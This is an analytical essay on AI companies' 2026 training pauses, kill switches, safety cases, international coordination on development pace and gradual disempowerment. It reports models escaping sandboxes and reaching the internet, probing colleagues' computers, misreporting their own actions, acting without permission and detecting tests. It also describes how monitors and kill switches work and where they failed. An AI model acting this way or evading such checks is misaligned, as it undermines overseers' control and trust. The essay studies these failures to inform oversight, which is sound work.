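Noticing an accident quickly helps only if somebody then stops the work that caused it. AI companies stopped such work several times between July and October 2026, usually for days or weeks. These pauses are the first practical evidence of how well the industry can stop.

### The pauses of 2026

After discovering the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August. The largest planned run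 stayed on hold until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

Another warning had come on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI held back any Astra work that lacked stronger controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily, and that it may be the first frontier developer to slow one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later.

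In July, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during cyber tests. Its post of 31 August, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic also said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The two statements are compatible because a company can suspend its riskiest work without slowing the rest.

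OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model in training used a network configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Teams of its own agents then tried to break out of the research environment. They escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

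OpenAI made a separate decision, reported on 28 September, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. According to Wall Street Journal passages quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

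| Decision | Trigger | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning | Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Smaller runs and customer products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds its largest run | The same | Smaller runs and evaluations | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic suspends risky tests and training | Break-ins found in July | Lower-risk training | Several weeks |
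| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | Internet access on 20 September | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Work on the base model | Never released |

In each case the company decided for itself when to stop and what would count as ready to resume.

### From the alarm to the restart

A company should write down its trigger before it knows which model will set it off. OpenAI had done this for Astra. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for those at "Critical". A company can still withdraw a written trigger. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026, partly because rivals might keep training.

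The next decision is how much to stop. Pausing one run causes little disruption, but other runs may have the same fault. A sensible rule is to stop everything that shares the suspected cause, such as a network, a training environment or a model, and then clear each piece of work separately, as OpenAI did in July.

Someone also needs clear authority to act. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But staff didn't shut the run down by hand until about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run failed to stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".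 OpenAI already had a 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but it didn't help when people assumed that software would enforce it.

One person on duty should therefore be able to stop a run alone, but restarting it should take several people, including some who don't depend on the run's success. OpenAI says its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions. This board committee could help decide whether to restart a run, but it couldn't respond to an alert in the middle of the night. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware regulators made oversight by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a key part of their agreements on OpenAI's restructuring.

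Stopping an agent safely is harder than closing a program. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch the company has built to stop its agents. Every research job needs an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks that the job still has permission before producing more output. Once somebody withdraws permission, output stops within 35 seconds, whatever the job does. Output also stops if the switch fails.

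Programs an agent has started may keep running after it is stopped, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. Staff have to end those programs, cancel any passwords the agent holds and preserve its records before anyone repairs the system. Abruptly stopping an agent that is doing a customer's work could leave a payment or a database change half finished. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra may prompt a ChatGPT user to review a suspicious action before the agent continues, but when a company runs Astra inside its own software, the task stops. Customers who give agents essential work therefore need a way for a person to take over.

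The diagnosis should explain why the model tried to misbehave as well as how it got out. If researchers only close the gap in network security, the next model may try to get out another way. To find what produces the behaviour, they can retrain the model without one part of its training, or rerun it many times from the same point.

On 20 July, OpenAI described how it had withdrawn and later restored limited access to an internal model built for long tasks. It had used one kind of restart test, replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model, without good reason, looked through other computers under its owner's account and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues.

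Replays only show whether a company has fixed an old problem, so a restart test also needs new attacks. For Astra, OpenAI built traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding computers instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement. However, ruling out a rate above about 1% would take 300 tests with no attempted attacks, and a model that recognised the traps would also pass.

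The test before the October restart was more thorough because the attackers were free to find their own routes, but OpenAI ran it and judged the results. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Outsiders should verify such fixes before training restarts.

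### Safety cases for training runs

The usual procedure lets a company train until something goes wrong. On 28 September, while its own training was still paused, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should instead have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

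Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use safety cases. Researchers have often discussed them as a condition of releasing AI systems, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them in terms of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, and the accidents of 2026 suggest that safety cases are badly needed at that stage.

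A case for a training run might claim that the run will not cause a serious event. It would have to show that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that it could not get out if it did, and that somebody would notice and stop it if it got out anyway. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describe what OpenAI would include:

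- reviews of the training tasks, so that cheating doesn't earn rewards, and limits on how often a model may recognise tests before the run has to stop
- several layers of isolation, with repeated attempts to break them, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
- live monitoring that automatically pauses a run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time
- a dissent report, in which somebody from another team looks for holes in the argument and the training team has to reply
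- a plan for pausing every affected run if a new flaw undermines the case

Senior leaders would then review the case. The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have a veto. OpenAI would also publish its findings after investigating a serious incident and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

The dissent report is probably the best idea on the list, because it makes finding faults part of someone's job. The vetoes are less independent than they look. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, so one veto holder may report to another. thezvi would also give vetoes to board members and technical staff. He wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it, which would give companies earlier warnings.

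His broader objection is that a list of known dangers can't cover the unknown ones, and he doubts that completing the whole list would make a sufficiently advanced AI safe. Anthropic set a higher standard in its earlier sketches of safety cases, which said a case should ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Completing a checklist of precautions isn't enough to derive such a limit. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that new abilities make them harder to write for AI than for aircraft.

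OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. It adds that these requirements slow the company's releases.

### False alarms and late alarms

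After a warning, a company risks stopping for a false alarm or continuing through a real one. Suppose a two-week halt costs $100 million and would prevent a $10 billion accident if the alarm is real. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of a real alarm is above 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 halts would prove unnecessary, so even a good policy would often look wasteful. If pausing only the suspect run costs $1 million and would prevent the same accident, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000.

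It is therefore usually better to stop part of the work early and widen the halt as evidence accumulates than to wait for proof. OpenAI acted on Astra 25 days before it confirmed the "Critical" rating, but in May it had kept working despite the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach. Staff can still learn to ignore real alarms if too many are false. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops followed false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether its threshold for stopping is reasonable.

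Fast progress makes a late alarm much less useful. If the time horizon doubles every four months and development continues during a three-month investigation, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7. A company that starts investigating a model with a 24-hour horizon will have one with a 40-hour horizon by the time it decides what to do. If the existing safeguards would fail at 40 hours, the trigger for an investigation has to be at 24 hours.

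| Doubling time | Growth during a three-month investigation | Trigger needed to act by 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| Two months | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| One month | 8 times | 5 hours |

Any gap between tests adds to the delay. At a four-month doubling time, testing only once a month would mean lowering the trigger from 24 hours to 20. Alternatively, the company could stop development when the investigation begins, so that the model under study is still its best when the investigation ends.

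A similar calculation applies to accidents in progress. When OpenAI replayed the July breach with its new monitors, the monitors alerted staff about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents entered Hugging Face. Staff could have taken another half hour to decide what to do and still had plenty of time. But if the agents had worked thirty times as fast, they would have entered Hugging Face at about the time staff gave the order to stop.

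### Whether the pauses slowed progress

The holds probably slowed research inside OpenAI, but not by an amount anyone could see from outside. The company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", but Astra came out 27 days after the August hold began. By late November the best public models were about four and a half months ahead of Epoch's trend.

Even a complete stop would have been hard to detect. The Epoch index rises 14 points a year, so two weeks without any progress would reduce the gain by about half a point, and the 11 days in September would reduce it by slightly less. The total is about one point, while a single model's score is uncertain by three. The six-week delay Anthropic announced on 30 November would reduce the gain by 1.6 points if all the company's progress stopped, but some will continue.

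The new monitoring may delay progress as much as the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. If all of OpenAI's compute were monitored at that rate, the company would need 1.2 times as much for the same work. That is about a month's growth if effective compute rises tenfold a year. The true delay is shorter because much of the compute is unmonitored, and it would happen only once, so it would not lengthen the doubling time.

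Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had a more visible effect on releases. OpenAI's customers waited 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 56 days between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI could use the extra time to improve the same base model, so missing a release doesn't mean it lost an equal amount of progress.

To measure the effect properly, outsiders would need the planned and actual dates of each run, the number of chips that stood idle or moved to other work, and internal test scores from before and after. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. That would help to show delays in the early stage of training, when models learn from text, but it would be much less useful for detecting pauses in reinforcement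 learning, which is meant to improve how well models carry out tasks.

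## Holding rival companies and countries to one pace

When one company pauses and its rivals don't, the frontier hardly slows down, and the company that paused has less influence over what its rivals do. A common pace therefore depends on each company and country believing that the others will keep to it.

### Why companies that want to slow down may still race

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, must each choose between slowing down and racing. The scores below are invented. Higher scores mean better outcomes, and A's score comes first.

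| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two rival companies each do best if both slow down. But a company that slows alone loses customers, investors and researchers without making the world much safer. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. Two companies that want a slowdown will therefore both race if each is only 60% sure that the other will slow. A slowdown is harder to achieve with more companies. With five, each has to rely on four others, and if each of those is 90% likely to slow, the chance that all four will is 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold.

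Automated research puts a company that slows down alone further behind. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). If one of them had AI that could do all of its research around the clock, it might get several months ahead and keep pulling away. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If the score for slowing alone fell from 0 to −4, each company would have to be 86% sure that the other would slow down too.

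Fast detection has the opposite effect. If A could find out within weeks that B was racing, and then speed up again, A would lose less by slowing alone. Raising A's score for slowing alone from 0 to 1.5 lowers the required confidence from two thirds to one third. A penalty that reduces a company's score for racing by one point on average has the same effect.

But the incentives could be worse than in the table. A company might expect to dominate the world economy if it reached superintelligence first, which would make racing alone worth 5 instead of 3. Each company would then race even if it were certain that the other would slow down, so reassurance would achieve nothing. Slowing becomes the better choice, whatever the other company does, only if racing carries an expected penalty of more than two points. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught has to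 be more than four points.

### Promises with a way out

Two company policies already make safety commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

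Each clause is defensible, since a company that pauses while a careless rival overtakes it may leave the world worse off. But when several companies have such clauses, there may be no company that has to pause. Anthropic's condition applies only to a company that is well ahead, and in November its best public model and OpenAI's were about level. By that standard, neither company would have had to pause when competition between them was most intense.

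Anthropic's six-week delay to its next base model went further than its policy required. A small delay is a sensible first move in an assurance game because it gives rivals some evidence of good faith and sets the company back only a little. It works better if rivals can check that the delay is real.

### Remedies, from standards to compulsory limits

Shared standards are the mildest remedy because they define what counts as slowing down but don't force anyone to do it. If companies had no common definition, one could claim to have slowed by postponing a release and another by shrinking a training run, and neither would know whether the other had kept its word.

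Evaluators embedded in each company can supply the missing confidence, but only if they can tell its rivals whether it is keeping to a limit. OpenAI doesn't need to see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report to learn this about Anthropic. An evaluator could publish a "yes" or "no" each month without revealing trade secrets. For this to work, the companies would have to agree beforehand that none of them could delay or edit the answer.

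In a July essay described by Business Standard, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and perhaps eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Elon Musk suggested a looser arrangement that month, in which developers would give competitors early access to new models to look for security risks. Competitors have the skills to do this, but they also have a reason to exaggerate problems, and early access would show them the performance they had to beat.

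American nuclear power companies set up a body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends experienced staff to inspect other companies' plants. The Institute has a good reputation, but it has always worked alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down. An AI standards body without such a regulator would depend on its members choosing to obey it when the stakes were highest.

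Companies that agree to go slower may also break competition law. The Sherman Act forbids American companies to restrain trade by agreement, and a joint promise to delay better products could count as such an agreement. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. AI companies could argue that the carmakers' agreement harmed the public while theirs protected it, but they would be arguing this in court, after taking the legal risk.

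The government could give companies permission in advance to coordinate their pace. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies that gives those following it a defence against competition lawsuits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that rival suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Permission alone would help in an assurance game, where each company wants to cooperate if the others do, but not if each preferred to race whatever the others did.

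The main difference between compulsory audits and embedded evaluators is that the government orders the audits and receives the results. A company can't end an audit because it dislikes the auditor. But an auditor who finds a problem may still have no power to stop anything. 80,000 Hours reports that the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra found that, around half the time, the model could detect that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

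Under a licensing system, that answer would have blocked the release, because the company would have to make the case for permission. Regulators license aircraft and medicines this way. But nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable AI is safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI any better than developers do. A regulator in that position would either refuse every licence or approve models on weak evidence.

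Compulsory limits, such as a ceiling on training compute or a minimum wait between models, avoid part of this problem because an inspector only has to check whether a company stayed within the limit, which is much easier than deciding whether its model is safe. If the penalty is large, limits also change companies' incentives more than any other remedy. They are also the remedy that companies are least able to create by themselves.

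### September's pledges by the end of November

In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same practice. Hassabis and Musk praised Amodei's essay, but their praise doesn't commit their companies to anything.

Companies mostly took the steps that followed on their own, such as OpenAI's 11-day pause and Anthropic's six-week delay. Anthropic also chose a much shorter wait before using new models in research than Amodei has proposed for everyone. This gap fits an assurance game, in which a company will accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Amodei also added the evaluators to his legislative proposals, which suggests he doesn't expect voluntary pledges to be enough.

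Business Standard doubted in September that voluntary restraint could survive the competition for customers, capital and researchers. The companies did slightly better than that in the autumn, accepting some delays while their rivals kept working. But those delays lasted days or weeks, and the one- or two-year slowdown Amodei had in mind would hurt a company far more.

### What the law can do about speed

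Existing laws mainly require companies to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law sets a maximum rate of progress.

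California's law can affect pace indirectly. A company breaks the law if its framework says it will stop training at a certain threshold and it continues anyway. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so it has an incentive to promise less. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which would be a tiny fraction of a point in the payoff table. A company with $10 billion in yearly sales takes in that much in less than an hour.

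The European Union's AI Act has more force. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer has to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and can require it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission could use these powers to delay a dangerous release in Europe, and the threat of losing European customers might influence development elsewhere. But the act doesn't limit how quickly one model may follow another, and a company could keep using a model for research in the United States while it waited for approval in Europe.

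The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still, because it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and the Associated Press reported that they would "self-police". The accord could still be useful if each company's auditor reported the same kinds of facts in the same form, because rivals could then compare the reports.

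### Trump's and Huang's objections

Trump signed the accord but opposes binding limits. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred name for AI). He called the technology "almost completely good" and said rules could destroy its potential, though he accepted that it had some bad elements and needed watching. In September, his stated reason for not adding guardrails had been to preserve American leadership.

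Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November, has objected on other grounds. In Paris in June 2025 he said that developing AI safely meant developing it in the open, and he criticised Amodei for supposedly believing AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said so. Huang had a point about openness, because outsiders find faults that a company misses. But a limit on pace needn't favour one company, and publishing a model's weights makes a later slowdown harder. Huang also had a commercial interest in a faster pace, because Nvidia sells more chips when its customers race.

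Whether a limit would threaten American leadership, which is Trump's concern, depends on the kind of limit governments choose. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead makes American models 2.8 times as capable. If both countries agreed to a doubling time of twelve months, that ratio would stay the same, but China would need 18 months to reach the current American level. An equal growth rate would therefore protect the American lead, and China would have good reason to refuse it. A fixed ceiling would eliminate the lead, because the leader would stop there while the follower caught up. Negotiators would have to find something in between, such as a ceiling that rises slowly for everyone.

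### How one country could check another

If countries couldn't check whether others were keeping to a limit, they would be in the same position as the two companies. The most detailed plan for checking is in a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The agreement aims to halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as alignment research needs, potentially decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted both training runs and research, and each would be free to verify the other's compliance independently.

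The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are very strict. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the maximum allowed. People could keep using existing models.

Verification would start with counting chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few factories can make. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the buyer. They would have to find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers.

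The coalition would then move the chips to places it could inspect. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in a typical training run, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computation. A hidden cluster of 1,000, costing about $31 million at the same prices, would need only a month. The inspectors would therefore have to find every hidden cluster, even fairly small ones.

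A limit near today's frontier would be easier to check. If it were set at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand hidden chips would take about 80 years to reach it. A cheater would need roughly 100,000 chips running for most of a year, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. Stricter limits therefore require more intrusive inspections. Under either limit, though, better algorithms would slowly make small hidden clusters more dangerous.

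Inspectors would also have to know what the chips in a monitored data centre were doing. Under MIRI's plan, they would first distinguish training from running existing models. They would initially have continuous physical access, while the coalition worked on tamper-resistant devices in the chips that could do part of the inspectors' work. Training is getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use because, in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use until the developer updates the model with the results.

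Finally, the coalition would restrict research, because otherwise better algorithms would make each permitted run more powerful. The draft would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or helps people evade inspection, citing government restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. This would be the hardest part to verify, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre, so governments would rely heavily on insiders. Two Anthropic employees who resigned in late summer spoke publicly about their fears, but Chinese researchers would take a much greater risk by doing the same.

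| Step | What exists today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Export licences and sales records | A register that both countries trust |
| Inspect data centres | Satellite images, building permits, electricity records | A right of entry for foreign inspectors |
| Check how chips are used | Companies' own logs | Tamper-resistant devices that both countries accept |
| Limit research | Secrecy laws for weapons research | Any comparable agreement for AI |

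Even the first row is incomplete. The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Chinese orders have been few, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes to China's efforts to build its own chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also describes new American restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. A register would have to cover Chinese factories and rented chips as well as Nvidia's sales. It would also have to be more reliable than export controls, since in November officials were investigating alleged smuggling of top-end chips.

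MIRI's researchers believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They admit that the political will is lacking, that the plan would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. In their view, a deal between the United States and China alone would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. That might be long enough for the extra year or two Amodei wants, but it is far too short for a slowdown lasting until 2040.

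The AI Futures Project, which proposes that longer slowdown, wants a deal between all the major powers. Its plan depends more on openness about everything but model weights, so that outside groups could "check the AI company's homework", as Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Axios. That openness would make cheating within participating companies easier to spot. But it would also let anyone with a hidden cluster use those companies' best algorithms, so the plan would still need a reliable chip count.

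### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose a rival plan that relies on deterrence instead of inspection. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under the plan, if one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and fear of this would keep any country from trying.

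The paper claims that something like this already exists. A training run large enough to produce superintelligence would need a huge, visible facility, and a rival could use spies, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missiles against it. To make this threat more stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on a ladder of escalation, build data centres far from cities and distinguish acceptable projects from destabilising ones. It also recommends keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and making more chips domestically.

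Deterrence has an advantage over a treaty because it needs neither trust nor shared inspectors. But thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that it depends on every country believing that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, that they will attack, and that the attack will either work or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognise than the last step before superintelligence.

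Smooth progress would make this even harder to recognize. If capability doubles every four months, no single doubling stands out as the moment to attack. A country might wait too long for an obvious jump, or attack early and start a war over an ordinary model.

Sabotage may not achieve much either. According to the paper, a well-funded effort would probably delay a project by months. thezvi doubts even that, since developers keep backups and AI will increasingly check the work. A three-month delay would not cancel a six-month lead, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and every successful attack on a data centre would itself be a serious incident. Deterrence might hold the world to a slower pace, but scaling would stay uneventful only if nobody had to carry out the threat.

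### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under this arrangement in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling the regular dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government as calling it an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in November or sooner.

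Describing the American aims on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This part of the agenda comes closest to setting a common pace, because countries can't agree on a limit to capability unless they measure capability in the same way. Bessent added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

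Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was the meeting's main result on AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions it, and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The agreement is a sensible precaution against accidental war, but it doesn't affect how fast either country develops AI.

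The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). It is unclear whether that round took place.

The incident channel is the most concrete achievement so far, and it could matter a great deal because an accident can look like an attack. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, Beijing might think the breach was deliberate. The researcher Christopher LaRoche makes this argument for a hotline in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Australia about its breach, so a hotline would also need a rule requiring companies to report incidents to their own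 government within hours.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. That willingness could fade if China caught up. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A realistic goal for that meeting would be to agree on a definition of an incident and a common set of model tests, since any later deal on pace would need both.

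## Judging whether a smooth path would be a safe one

Suppose AI passed the scorecard every quarter until it far exceeded people at nearly everything. In his essay, Altman expects people to cope, because they can adapt to almost anything. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people can't adapt to some changes, just as they can't adapt to decapitation. Altman also reassured readers that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, but Mowshowitz pointed out that people did both in 1000 BCE. He also doubted that people would stay useful by working with AI. In chess, a human working with a program could beat the program alone for a while, but eventually the human added nothing.

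Mowshowitz summarised Altman's plan as solving alignment, spreading superintelligence widely and muddling through. He thinks its parts conflict. If everybody can use a superintelligence freely, it is unclear who would make all those systems act on what people collectively want. He read Altman's closing wish for smooth scaling as a way of telling governments not to regulate him. That reading looks weaker now that Altman has called for limits on superintelligence, but Altman's essay doesn't explain how people would stay in charge.

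### Losing control a little at a time

Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because businesses need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this protection without any AI system trying to seize power. As AI gets better and cheaper, organisations that replace people with it outcompete those that don't. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies earning those profits can spend them on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the change.

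People could gradually lose control even if everyone acts sensibly. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better. The board would probably not overrule it again. If people's share of important decisions shrank by 10% a year, no single year would seem alarming and no failure would appear on the scorecard, but after 20 years people would be making only about 12% of those decisions.

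People can rely on AI without losing control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back.

The rough notes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* give good reasons to doubt that everyone would lose control. People would still own the companies and the chips. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did, governments could tax their wages heavily. People with money would still decide which films and books sold. The leaders of the biggest countries and AI companies are also few enough to make a deal, and they could ask truthful AI systems to warn them of trouble. The notes therefore treat concentration of power in a few hands, or misaligned AI, as the greater danger, and put the chance that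 everybody loses power despite aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either.

That would be little comfort to someone who owns no shares and lives under a government that no longer needs workers. The reply also relies on the leaders being able to cooperate. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors doubted that even perfectly loyal AI advisers would ensure cooperation. In an arms race between small states, for example, cleverer diplomats might find a settlement, or better ways to commit their side to never backing down. The author wasn't certain which was more likely.

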